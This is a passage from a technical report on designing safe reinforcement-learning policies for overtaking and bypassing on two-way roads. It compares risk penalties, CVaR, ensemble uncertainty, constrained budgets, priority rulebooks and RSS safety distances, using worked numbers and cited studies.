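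The paper's formula penalises running into the van about twice as heavily as standing in the path of the oncoming car, even though a crash with the oncoming car would involve six times as much energy. The formula also weakens the incentive to leave the opposing lane. On the crash penalty alone, stopping beside the van scores no worse than finishing the pass at full speed, even if stopping doubles the chance of a collision.

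A penalty based on closing speed would rank the crashes correctly and still reward braking, since stopping reduces the closing speed from 70 to 50 km/h. It would miss other factors in injury, such as whether the oncoming road user is a 40-tonne truck or a cyclist. An expected-harm penalty accounts for these by multiplying the chance of each possible collision by the injury it would probably cause.

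Suppose one way past the van carries a 1 per cent chance of scraping it at 20 km/h, and another carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a head-on crash at a closing speed of 100 km/h. A flat crash penalty makes the risk of a scrape look ten times worse, but if harm grows with the square of closing speed, the head-on risk is 2.5 times worse.

Penalising expected harm can also make a policy too cautious. On a two-way road, the car regularly passes oncoming vehicles at closing speeds above 100 km/h, with little more than a metre between it and them. If the policy overestimates the chance that one of them will swerve, the severity of a head-on crash magnifies the error, and the car may brake or drive close to the verge whenever it meets traffic.

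### Judging a pass by its worst outcomes

All these penalties still feed into an average, which can hide rare disasters. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) describes how ordinary reinforcement learning ranks a risky action above a safer one whenever the risky action's average return is higher, however bad its worst outcomes are.

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the range of possible returns as well as their average. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) uses a network that receives the situation and a fraction $\tau$ between 0 and 1. For each action, the network estimates the return that a fraction $\tau$ of outcomes will fall below. To learn the 10 per cent point, training penalises an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where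 about a tenth of the outcomes are worse.

The policy can then choose the action with the best conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} Z_\tau \, d\tau$$

$Z_\tau$ is the return at fraction $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes to include. CVaR is the ordinary average when $\alpha$ is 1 and the average of the worst tenth of outcomes when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

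In the truck example from the second section, following the truck returned 26.7 points, passing it successfully returned 36, and crashing returned −46. Suppose the chance of a crash is 5 per cent.

| Outcomes included | Passing | Following | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ($\alpha = 1$) | 31.9 | 26.7 | Pass |
| Worst half ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 27.8 | 26.7 | Pass |
| Worst tenth ($\alpha = 0.1$) | −5.0 | 26.7 | Wait |

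Half of the worst tenth of outcomes are crashes, so passing scores the average of 36 and −46. If the chance of a crash is $p$, crashes make up $p/\alpha$ of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. If the return from following is certain, the policy passes only when $p$ is below $\alpha p^*$, where $p^*$ is the highest acceptable crash probability under the ordinary average. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 therefore lowers the limit from 11 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

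A larger crash penalty could have the same effect, but a very large one would bring back the training problems described in the second section. CVaR leaves the rewards unchanged, but it still needs data. To lower the limit to one in ten million, $\alpha$ would have to be about one in a million, and the network would have to learn what happens in the worst millionth of passes.

### What caution cost at blind intersections

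Hoel and colleagues tested CVaR on a 12 m truck crossing an intersection where obstacles hid the side roads. The truck approached at 15 m/s and chose each second whether to go, hold its speed or stop. It earned 10 points for crossing and lost 10 for a crash or a near miss. The crossing cars did not brake or otherwise react to the truck.

With sparse traffic, the policy that maximised its average return drove through at full speed if it saw nobody, and crashed in 10.8 per cent of test drives. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the policy slowed where it could not see. It crashed in 0.1 per cent of drives, but its average crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

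The acceptable crash probability explains this large change. With the study's discount of 0.95 per second, the first policy could gain by saving those eight seconds as long as the chance of a crash stayed below about 16 per cent, and the actual risk was 10.8 per cent. Halving $\alpha$ halves the limit to about 8 per cent, below the actual risk, so slowing down becomes the better choice. Both networks had estimated the danger but gave it different weights.

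The team also tried a limit on the variance of predicted returns. If the best action exceeded this limit, the truck stopped before the intersection, provided it still could. The table shows results in dense traffic.

| Method | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Moderate variance limit | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
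| Strict variance limit | 0.0% | 61.2 s |

The moderate variance limit matched the strictest CVaR setting with less delay, and engineers can adjust it without retraining. But variance also rises when outcomes might be better than expected. For example, a policy waiting behind a truck that may soon turn off has uncertain returns even though there is no danger. The strict limit was excessively cautious, nearly doubling the crossing time to prevent the last 1.7 per cent of collisions.

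CVaR can also fail during training. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated car had to follow an erratic driver as closely as possible without colliding. That driver braked hard in only about 4 per cent of drives. A standard CVaR method did not learn a reasonable policy, and even its worst outcomes were worse than those of a policy trained on average outcomes. This is probably because such methods learn only from the worst drives in each batch, which early in training show many ways to fail and few ways to succeed. The study's own method learned to keep a safer distance and to use the accelerator and brake less often.

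Risk-averse driving can still be fast. *RACER* (2024) applied risk aversion to a physical robot on rough outdoor ground, aiming to drive as fast as possible while avoiding high-speed collisions and rollovers. The idea was that fewer failures during training would also make the robot faster in the end.

### A cautious policy that hit more cars

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019), Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues tested a related method in traffic with an opposing lane. They trained a policy in CARLA with a penalty of 1 for any infraction and a small reward for progress, then compared choosing actions by average return with choosing them by the 10th percentile of the return distribution. Each version drove about 100 km.

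| Measure | Average return | 10 per cent point |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between entries to the opposing lane | 1.35 km | 4.55 km |
| Distance between collisions with cars | 1.53 km | 0.70 km |
| Average impact in those collisions | 1,079 | 497 |
| Distance between collisions with pedestrians | 16.4 km | 52.3 km |

The cautious version entered the opposing lane much less often but hit other cars twice as often. Its collisions were about half as severe, so the total impact from hitting cars was roughly the same in both versions. The reward may be partly responsible, because it deducted the same 1 point for a head-on crash as for a brief entry into the opposing lane.

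The 10 per cent point also differs from CVaR because it does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. In the truck example, a pass with a 5 per cent chance of a crash has a 10 per cent point of 36, the value of a successful pass. A policy using that measure would pass, while one using CVaR with $\alpha$ at 0.1 would wait.

### Oncoming traffic the car cannot see

A truck ahead can hide the vehicle that makes a pass dangerous. The car's position determines how much of the opposing lane it can see. For a truck 2.5 m wide, lanes 3.5 m wide and a sensor in the middle of the car, the table shows how far ahead the sensor can see along the centre of the opposing lane.

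| Car's position | 10 m behind the truck | 40 m behind the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of its lane | 28 m | 112 m |
| 75 cm further left | 55 m | 220 m |

Dropping back and moving left both help, although starting the overtake 40 m behind the truck instead of 20 m makes it 3.6 seconds longer. Even 220 m is less than half of the 550 m needed for the full pass, so the car has to be able to abort after it pulls out.

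A planner can instead assume that every hidden stretch of road contains a vehicle travelling at the speed limit, and avoid anywhere that vehicle could reach. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) tested such a planner behind a truck travelling at 12 m/s. With a speed limit of 20 m/s, the assumed vehicle could cover 150 m within the planner's 7.5-second horizon, so the car stayed behind the truck. At an intersection with a partly hidden side road, the same type of planner always stopped and never went through.

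This planner is flawed because it doesn't account for what the car will see later. Zhang and Fisac's alternative treats the problem as a pursuit game in which a hidden driver may behave as badly as possible within set limits. At each point on a planned path, it checks whether the car could still escape if that driver came into view. For an overtake, escape means reaching a safe position behind or ahead of the truck, not stopping in the opposing lane.

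In simulation, the car first slowed to see more of the opposing lane, then moved into it and held a steady speed while it looked past the truck. When the way was clear, it accelerated and completed the pass. In another run, an oncoming vehicle appeared earlier, and the car braked and returned to its lane. The planner had exact information about everything in view and used a simplified model of how vehicles move, so its guarantee may not hold with real sensors.

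A learned policy has to learn to slow down and edge left to see more, even though neither brings immediate progress. Recorded driving offers limited help with this. *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception* (2024) notes that encounters with hidden road users are rare in real data, and argues that a car with a very limited view needs to actively explore the area of conflict.

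Adding caution after training can make the policy undervalue edging out to see oncoming traffic. If a network learned from a policy that maximised its average return, its estimates for edging out are based on the car then taking risky gaps. A cautious policy using those estimates may not edge out, even though it would drop back safely if it saw an oncoming car. Hoel and colleagues give a small mathematical example of this error and conclude that the network needs retraining for each value of $\alpha$. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* instead varies $\alpha$ at random between training drives so that engineers can set it later. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) also trains policies whose caution engineers can adjust after deployment.

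### When trained networks disagree

The range of returns shows how uncertain an outcome is in situations like those the network was trained on, but it may be badly wrong in unfamiliar ones. Hoel and colleagues warned in 2020 that a policy trained on one-way roads would still choose an action if it met oncoming traffic, and give no sign that the situation was new. This concern is realistic for overtaking because Malayjerdi and colleagues found that several earlier studies had left out oncoming traffic.

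One way to detect unfamiliar situations is to train several networks and compare their estimates. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, trained ten. Each started from different random values, stored a random half of the simulated experience and included a fixed random component to make its estimates differ from the others'. Training brought the estimates together in situations with many examples, but they stayed apart in other situations.

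The team measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their average. In familiar traffic this ratio was about 0.04 for the chosen action and below 0.15 in 99 per cent of cases, so they ruled out any action with a ratio above 0.2. If no action remained, the car gave way, braking hard if necessary. This method prevented every collision in tests that resembled the training and most collisions in unfamiliar situations.

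In the 2021 experiments, Hoel and colleagues trained policies with crossing cars travelling at up to 15 m/s and tested them with cars at up to 25 m/s. Without a limit on disagreement, collisions rose sharply. A strict limit reduced them to almost zero, but more trucks ran out of time while waiting.

Combining both kinds of uncertainty reduced the delay. In dense but familiar traffic, a strict variance limit alone prevented all collisions, with an average crossing time of 71.1 seconds. A looser variance limit combined with a disagreement limit also prevented all collisions, with an average crossing time of 48.9 seconds. The disagreement limit added less than two seconds to the crossing time and removed the last 0.3 per cent of collisions.

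Even rare false alarms could be a problem in a long overtake. At four decisions a second, an 11-second pass involves 44 decisions. If one decision in 1,000 raised a false alarm, independently of the others, about 4 per cent of safe passes would trigger the fallback action.

The fallback has to suit the manoeuvre. The 2020 motorway policy's fallback was to stay in its lane and brake, which during an overtake would slow the car in the opposing lane. Hoel and colleagues stopped the truck only if it could halt before the intersection, because a truck stopped in the intersection might cause more collisions. An equivalent fallback for overtaking would keep the car behind the truck ahead if the pass had not started, drop back if the car had not yet reached the critical position, and finish the pass if it had.

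Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence of safety than disagreement is of danger. If every simulated oncoming driver brakes for a car that pulls out too late, all ten networks will learn to predict that braking. On a real road, the networks could then all recommend the same unsafe pass, with no disagreement to trigger the fallback.

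## Limits and priorities in place of weighted sums

However carefully a designer builds a risk penalty, adding it to a progress reward means that enough progress can make up for danger. Constrained learning keeps the two apart by maximising progress subject to a limit on expected cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[G_r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[G_c] \le \beta$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $G_r$ is its return from progress, and $G_c$ is the total cost of a drive, such as seconds spent in the opposing lane. The limit $\beta$ is the risk budget, which a designer can set in real-world units such as seconds instead of choosing a penalty in points.

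Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) argue in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* that a weighted sum gives the designer no control over the balance it produces. Suppose the sum subtracts 1 point for each second in the opposing lane. A policy that earns 30 points but spends 10 seconds there totals 20, the same as one that earns 20 points and never enters the lane, so training could produce either.

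### How a multiplier finds the penalty

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty and adjust its size during training. The policy maximises the average of $G_r - \lambda G_c$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the number of points that one unit of cost subtracts. After each round of training, the system compares the measured cost $\hat{G}_c$ with the budget and updates the multiplier with a small step size $\eta$:

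$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{G}_c - \beta)\right)$$

If the policy has gone over budget, the penalty rises and the next round produces more cautious driving. If it has stayed under, the penalty falls.

The policy is still trained on a weighted sum, but the designer sets the limit and the training algorithm adjusts the weight to meet it. However, the weight normally stops changing when training ends, so a car on busier roads than the simulator's can exceed the designer's limit.

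The 40-second example from the second section shows which passes a rising multiplier removes first. The cost here is one unit for each second the car spends in the opposing lane, and the last column ignores crash risk.

| Vehicle ahead | Points gained by passing | Time in opposing lane | Multiplier above which the car stops passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at 80 km/h | 0.4 | 22 s | 0.02 |
| Truck at 60 km/h | 9.3 | 7.3 s | 1.3 |
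| Van that never moves | 36 | 5.8 s | 6.2 |

With a multiplier of 2, the car goes round the van but overtakes neither truck. This order is sensible because the car first gives up the long passes that save little time.

Some limits fall between the averages that different weights produce. Suppose every vehicle ahead is a truck at 60 km/h and the limit is an average of 3 seconds in the opposing lane per truck. With a weight just below 1.3, the car always passes and averages 7.3 seconds, and with a weight just above 1.3 it never passes. The best policy that meets the limit passes 41 per cent of the trucks, chosen at random. Carrara and colleagues use a general result that the solution to such a problem is a random mixture of two fixed policies. They add that finding the right weight takes many simulations, because measurements of the quantity being limited vary so much between runs.

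### A budget for time in the opposing lane

Carrara and colleagues tested a budget on the manoeuvre this report is about. In their two-lane simulation, the car had slow vehicles ahead and oncoming vehicles in the other lane. Each drive lasted 15 seconds and involved two to six vehicles, whose behaviour varied at random. The car received every vehicle's position and speed, and could speed up, slow down, move left, move right or carry on.

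The reward was proportional to speed. Each step in the opposing lane added $1/H$ to the cost, where $H$ is the length of the drive, so a car that spent the whole drive there had a total cost of 1. The budget $\beta$ therefore capped the average share of time spent in the opposing lane. Neither the reward nor the cost included a term for collisions.

In ordinary constrained learning, the designer must choose the budget before training. Carrara and colleagues made it an input to the policy, so an engineer can change it afterwards, much as Gigaflow's engineers can change the reward weights. For each action, the network estimates the future reward and the future cost. The policy then picks the action, or the random mix of two actions, with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost fits the budget. It also sets the budget for the next step, so it can save some of the budget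 for a later pass.

Such a policy must be trained on both cautious and fast driving. Ordinary exploration tends towards the behaviour that earns the most reward, so the team started each training drive with a randomly chosen budget. In a separate maze test with one risky corridor and one safe one, ordinary exploration mostly missed the safe corridor, and the resulting policy did badly at low budgets.

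On the road, the budget changed the driving style considerably:

| Budget $\beta$ | Average time allowed per drive | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 s | Moves into the opposing lane at once, drives as fast as possible and changes lanes quickly to avoid oncoming vehicles |
| 0.2 | 3 s | Sometimes overtakes the vehicle ahead, then returns promptly |
| 0 | None | Stays in its lane and drives slowly |

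The team compared this single policy with ten policies trained separately, each with its own fixed multiplier. The single policy earned almost as much reward for a given cost, gave better control over the expected cost and varied less between training runs.

The policy did not always keep to its budget. With $\beta$ at 0, the average cost was about 0.1, or roughly 1.5 seconds of each 15-second drive. An overrun of 0.1 might be tolerable with a budget of 0.5, but a budget of 0 is supposed to keep the car out of the opposing lane altogether. Carrara and colleagues suggest that the network underestimated future cost because it learned from a limited sample and could only approximate that cost. They also prove that their update rule lacks the property that normally guarantees convergence, although training did converge in their experiments.

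$\beta$ is also only approximately a share of time, because the method discounts both costs and rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. If a step lasts one second, a budget of 0.2 allows about 3.4 seconds in the opposing lane at the start of the drive, but about 6.7 seconds if the car pulls out five seconds later. Discounting makes sense for progress, but facing oncoming traffic is just as dangerous later in the drive.

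### Making the cost follow the danger

Time in the opposing lane is easy to measure, but a limit on it counts a second in an empty lane with a clear view the same as a second in front of an approaching car. The limit can even encourage worse driving. In the first section's truck overtake, halving the two 20 m gaps shortens the pass from 11 seconds to 7.4, so pulling out late and cutting in close makes the limit easier to meet. If partial intrusions count, the limit also discourages the car from edging left to see past a truck.

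The table compares lane time with two costs that track danger more closely. The car takes 3 seconds to go round the parked van at 30 km/h, and oncoming traffic travels at 50 km/h. The third cost is how far the clear, visible road falls short of the 89 m needed to finish the bypass with one second to spare.

| Cost | Empty road, visible for 300 m | Oncoming car 80 m away | Bend hides the road beyond 50 m |
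|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds in the opposing lane | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Seconds there with an oncoming vehicle less than 3 s away | 0 | 2.4 | 0, unless one appears |
| Metres of clear road missing at the start | 0 | 9 | 39 |

Lane time does not distinguish the three cases. Counting only the seconds close to an oncoming vehicle distinguishes the first two. It can also work at the bend, because a simulator knows where the hidden vehicles are, so over many drives the policy would learn the average cost of going when it cannot see. But that average is only as accurate as the simulator's estimate of how often a vehicle comes round the bend. The missing-road cost does not depend on that estimate, because it treats the hidden stretch as unsafe.

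Both danger-based costs let the car stay in an empty opposing lane indefinitely. A designer could prevent this with two budgets, a strict one for danger and a looser one for time in that lane. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, note that their method can track a separate budget for each kind of cost.

### What an average limit allows

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many drives, so a single drive can exceed it. The average truck pass that Llorca and García filmed would put the car in the opposing lane for 60 per cent of a 15-second drive. An average limit of 20 per cent permits one such pass in every three drives. An average limit of 0.01 dangerous seconds per pass permits a car to spend 2.4 seconds in front of a close oncoming vehicle once in 240 passes. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*,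 warn that limits on expected cost can permit violations, especially early in training or when traffic differs from the training traffic.

One remedy is to apply conditional value at risk to the cost instead of the return. If the same limit of 0.01 seconds applied to the average over the worst tenth of passes, the car could have its 2.4-second encounter at most once in 2,400 passes. Carrara and colleagues mention another option, choosing the multiplier based on how far the cost rises above its mean.

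Limiting crashes directly is again difficult because crashes are rare. Suppose the limit is one crash in ten million passes and the system updates its multiplier every 10,000 passes. If the policy exactly meets the limit, about 999 updates in 1,000 follow a batch with no crash and lower the penalty slightly. The other follows a batch with one crash, a rate 1,000 times the limit, and raises the penalty sharply. The car would grow gradually less cautious for long periods and then suddenly more cautious. Limiting near misses and missing road instead gives the multiplier a steadier signal.

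### Ranking safety above progress

A designer can also refuse to trade safety for progress and rank the objectives instead. In the simplest kind of rulebook, the planner compares two plans on the highest-ranked rule and considers the next rule only if they tie. Suppose avoiding crashes comes first and progress second, and the car behind a truck has four options:

| Option | Chance of a crash | Delay |
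|---|---|---|
| Park at the roadside | Practically zero | Never arrives |
| Follow the truck | 1 in 100 million | 14 s |
| Wait for a long gap, then pass | 1 in 20 million | 2 s |
| Pass now in a short gap | 1 in 10,000 | None |

A planner that strictly ranks avoiding crashes above making progress will park the car, because parking has the lowest crash risk and the planner compares delays only when risks are equal. Risk estimates are rarely exactly equal, so the progress rule almost never applies. The ranking has the same effect as an infinite crash penalty, which makes the acceptable crash probability zero.

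A tolerance threshold lets progress count again. If the planner treats every risk below one in ten million as equal, the first three options tie on safety and the car waits for the long gap. Each rule ranked above progress needs its own tolerance. If "stay out of the opposing lane" ranked second with no tolerance, the car would follow the truck for the rest of the road.

A ranking with a tolerance is close to the constrained problem. Carrara and colleagues define the best policy with such a ranking. It must respect the budget, then earn as much reward as possible, and keep the cost low only to break ties. The weakness of this order is that safety beyond the threshold has almost no value. A pass with a crash risk of one in 11 million would rank above one with a risk of one in a billion if it were a tenth of a second faster. A designer could avoid this by also keeping a risk penalty in the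 reward, so that the limit rules out the worst gaps and the penalty separates the rest.

Limits also need a fallback for when no action meets them. Carrara and colleagues assume that some policy can always stay within budget. That may be false in the middle of an overtake, because an oncoming car can appear when finishing the pass and dropping back are both too risky. With a ranking, the planner can still choose the less dangerous of the two.

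### Tracking the budget during a drive

Brahmanage and Kumar enforce a budget without a multiplier. Their method is offline: it learns from a fixed set of recorded drives without trying actions itself. It first ignores the reward and learns the lowest future cost any policy could achieve after each action. It then permits an action only if that cost fits the remaining budget, and learns the most rewarding policy from the permitted actions. The cost estimates do not depend on the policy trained for reward, so training avoids the instability that can arise when a policy and a multiplier keep adjusting to each other.

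If traffic were fully predictable, the system could simply subtract each cost from the budget as it occurred. Because it is not, the method updates the remaining budget $\delta$ as follows:

$$\delta' = V_c(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_c(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

$Q_c(s,a)$ is the lowest expected cost after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V_c(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the situation that actually follows. $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

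Suppose a car has a budget of 0.5 dangerous seconds, and discounting is negligible. If it pulls out, there is a 10 per cent chance that an oncoming vehicle appears and makes at least 3 dangerous seconds unavoidable. The expected number of dangerous seconds is 0.3, so the method permits the pass, with 0.2 left over. The new budget is 0.2 if the road stays clear and 3.2 if a vehicle appears.

The average of the two outcomes is still 0.5, and Brahmanage and Kumar prove that such policies respect the overall limit on average if the cost estimates are exact. Raising the budget when things go wrong also ensures that the car always has a permitted action, even when it is caught mid-pass. But in one drive out of ten, the car may spend more than six times its original allowance in danger.

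The method kept its average cost within the limit of 1 in all 38 tasks of a standard benchmark. Nine of these were driving tasks in the MetaDrive simulator, where the rival methods could also adapt to different limits.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| CCAC | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| CDT | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Brahmanage and Kumar's method | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| LSPC | 0.74 | 1.24 |

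CCAC's tiny cost and negative reward suggest that it stayed safe by hardly making progress. The new method earned far more reward within the cost limit, but its average cost in one driving task was 0.94 with a spread of 0.17, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. The results table gives only one reward and one cost per task, so it does not show how the policies behaved near oncoming traffic.

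In a second test, which used about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, the event to avoid was coming within 555 m of another vessel. The method's rate of such encounters was 26 per cent, against 30 per cent for the human captains, and it reached the goal in 88 per cent of runs. It travelled more slowly than the captains, at 3.65 m/s against 4.44 m/s. CCAC had the lowest rate of close encounters, at 11 per cent, but never reached the goal.

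### Constrained driving on one-way roads

*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a multiplier with a limit on each planned manoeuvre. Candidate plans come from a policy trained with a multiplier, from the previous plan and from a rule-based driver. A learned model of traffic predicts each candidate's reward and cost. The planner discards candidates whose expected cost exceeds a budget and searches for the most rewarding of the rest. When the good plans differ widely, the system relies more on the rule-based driver.

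The cost function combines a risk field around vehicles and road edges with a fixed 5 points for a collision and 5 for a lane violation. If entering the opposing lane counted as a lane violation, it would add the same fixed penalty as a crash. But the tests used a simulated four-lane, one-way highway, where overtaking never involves oncoming traffic. The table shows the percentage of drives without a collision. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning method.

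| Method | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without a limit | 89.0 | 81.0 | 58.0 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 86.1 | 82.0 | 62.4 |
| Full system | 100 | 97.8 | 91.6 |
| Rule-based driver | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Adding a multiplier to SAC made little difference to safety, and in heavy traffic it raised the average cost from 20.2 to 25.4. The full system was much safer, but the rule-based driver never crashed. Liu and colleagues do not report a reward for that driver, so the table does not show how much progress it gave up to avoid crashes. Removing the rule-based driver from the full system lowered the collision-free rate in medium traffic from 97.8 to 85.4 per cent and raised the average speed from 30.8 to 32.3 m/s.

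The planner plans 15 steps ahead, which would be 1.5 seconds at ten decisions a second. The truck overtake in the first section takes 11 seconds. Planning 20 steps ahead made training unstable because errors in the learned traffic model built up. The policy's value estimates cover a longer period, but a planner that checks costs over such a short one could approve pulling out in front of an oncoming vehicle that is still several seconds away.

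Yan and colleagues replaced the budget with a filter that blocks unsafe actions. It calculates how much room the car needs to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, and makes similar checks for vehicles behind and in the next lane. Up to 11 networks, each with a different set of allowed actions, output candidate actions, and the car takes the first one that passes the filter. The networks receive a reward for speed only while the car keeps the safe distances.

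The tests of the system covered expressways and ramps, again without oncoming traffic, at speeds of up to 10 m/s. The table gives the percentage of drives without a collision.

| Task | Plain reinforcement learning | With a multiplier | With the action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, same direction | 8.6 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Joining from a ramp | 97.3 | 57.1 | 100 |
| Leaving by a ramp | 62.1 | 40.0 | 100 |
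| Two lanes, with other vehicles forcing their way in | 5.0 | 37.9 | 92.9 |

The multiplier helped greatly in one task and made two others worse. These results fit the complaint that multipliers are hard to set, although a team proposing a rival method may not have tuned this baseline as carefully as its own system. The filter did better throughout, but collisions still occurred in 7 per cent of the drives with forced lane changes.

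Retraining alone would not adapt this filter to a two-way road. Its distances are set for a vehicle ahead travelling in the same direction, but two vehicles approaching each other both need room to stop. If other vehicles are too close both ahead and behind and changing lanes is unsafe, the filter only permits the car to hold its speed. If the vehicle ahead were oncoming, the car would keep driving straight towards it.

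## Safety checks outside the policy, and how caution stalls a car

Yan and colleagues designed their action filter for one-way traffic. On a two-way road, a check also needs a rule for vehicles approaching each other, and a fallback that does not leave the car stopped in the opposing lane.

### How a check overrules a policy

A safety check outside the policy is a separate program that compares the policy's proposed action or path with fixed safety rules before the car carries it out. The program can accept the proposal, alter it (for example by lowering the speed) or replace it. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes one version, the simplex architecture. The learned policy normally drives, but a switch hands control to a simple backup controller as soon as a safety condition fails. The policy regains control only when the condition holds with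 some margin, which keeps the system from switching rapidly back and forth.

A check can also remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) covers checks both before and after the policy's choice, and calls them shields.

The main argument for keeping the safety check separate from the policy is that it reduces testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. Showing that an automated car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. If the check is sound whatever the policy proposes, they can retrain the policy without repeating those miles. The check still depends on the car's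 sensors to detect the oncoming vehicle.

### The RSS distance between oncoming vehicles

The same paper introduced RSS and gives the minimum safe distance between two vehicles travelling towards each other in one lane. In slightly simpler notation, it is

$$d_{\min} = \frac{v_1 + v_1'}{2}\,\rho + \frac{v_1'^2}{2b_1} + \frac{v_2 + v_2'}{2}\,\rho + \frac{v_2'^2}{2b_2}, \qquad v_i' = v_i + a\rho$$

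- $v_1$ is the speed of the oncoming vehicle, which is in its correct lane, and $v_2$ is the speed of the passing car.
- $\rho$ is the response time, before either vehicle brakes.
- $a$ is the most that either vehicle accelerates during the response time, so $v_1'$ and $v_2'$ are the highest speeds they could reach.
- $b_1$ is the least braking to expect from the oncoming vehicle, and $b_2$ the least to expect from the passing car. $b_2$ is larger, because the vehicle on the wrong side should brake harder.

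Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators, so the ones here are illustrative. In the truck overtake from the first section, the car and the oncoming vehicle are both travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s). Assume that each accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, then brakes at 5 m/s² for the car and 3 m/s² for the oncoming vehicle. Each vehicle covers 26 m during the response time and reaches 27 m/s. The car then needs 72.9 m to stop and the oncoming vehicle needs 121.5 m, so together they cover about 246 m, including the response time.

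*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) includes formal proofs for this opposite-direction case, but the formula covers only the present moment. A car that pulls out with 600 m of clear road satisfies it. Seven seconds later, the car's front bumper has just passed the truck's, the oncoming vehicle is 246 m away, and the rule requires the car to brake. To finish the pass without triggering the rule, the car needs 796 m of clear road, which is 550 m for the pass and 246 m left at the end. A check therefore has to account for the gap at the end of the pass before the car enters the oncoming lane.

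The table varies the response time and the assumed braking. It uses the rolling bypass of the van at 30 km/h, with oncoming traffic at 50 km/h.

| Response time | Braking, oncoming vehicle / car (m/s²) | RSS distance, truck overtake | Clear road needed | RSS distance, van bypass | Clear road needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3 / 5 | 246 m | 796 m | 77 m | 144 m |
| 0.5 s | 3 / 5 | 206 m | 756 m | 57 m | 124 m |
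| 2 s | 3 / 5 | 332 m | 882 m | 121 m | 188 m |
| 1 s | 2 / 4 | 325 m | 875 m | 101 m | 167 m |
| 1 s | 5 / 8 | 170 m | 720 m | 56 m | 123 m |

On a street where the car can see 150 m ahead, three of these settings allow the van bypass, and the other two forbid it however long the car waits. None allows the truck overtake on a road that only just meets the 615 m American design standard.

$b_1$ is the riskiest value to get wrong because it describes someone else's driving. As $b_1$ falls towards zero, the safe distance grows without limit, so a car that allowed for oncoming drivers who never brake could never use the opposing lane under this formula. A larger $b_1$ lets the car use more gaps, including some that are too short if the oncoming driver is looking at a phone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off, arguing that driving becomes impossible if a driver has to allow for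 everyone else's most extreme behaviour, and that regulators should set reasonable assumptions.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, explains that the proofs behind the guarantee assume other vehicles also follow the method's principles. It adds that human drivers may not follow them, and that safety is often unachievable when other vehicles don't.

### When braking leaves the car in the opposing lane

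Once the distance becomes unsafe, RSS requires both vehicles to brake to a stop after the response time. If the other driver doesn't comply, the car must also take evasive action if it can do so without causing another accident. The braking requirement still applies during that action, so after the response time the car may steer back but may not speed up to finish the pass.

Beside a moving truck, this works better than it sounds, because the truck drives on and leaves a space to steer into. The next table compares the two ways to end the truck overtake. It assumes the oncoming vehicle holds 90 km/h, and the car accepts 5 m of clearance from the truck and either holds its speed or brakes at 5 m/s². It ignores the time needed to steer.

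| Car's front bumper | Finishing the pass | Dropping back |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the truck's rear | 4.7 s, 234 m of road | 2.9 s, 124 m of road |
| Halfway along the truck | 3.2 s, 162 m | 3.6 s, 149 m |
| Level with the truck's front | 1.8 s, 90 m | 4.2 s, 166 m |

Braking is clearly safer until the car is about halfway past the truck. After that, braking keeps the car in the opposing lane longer and uses more road than completing the pass.

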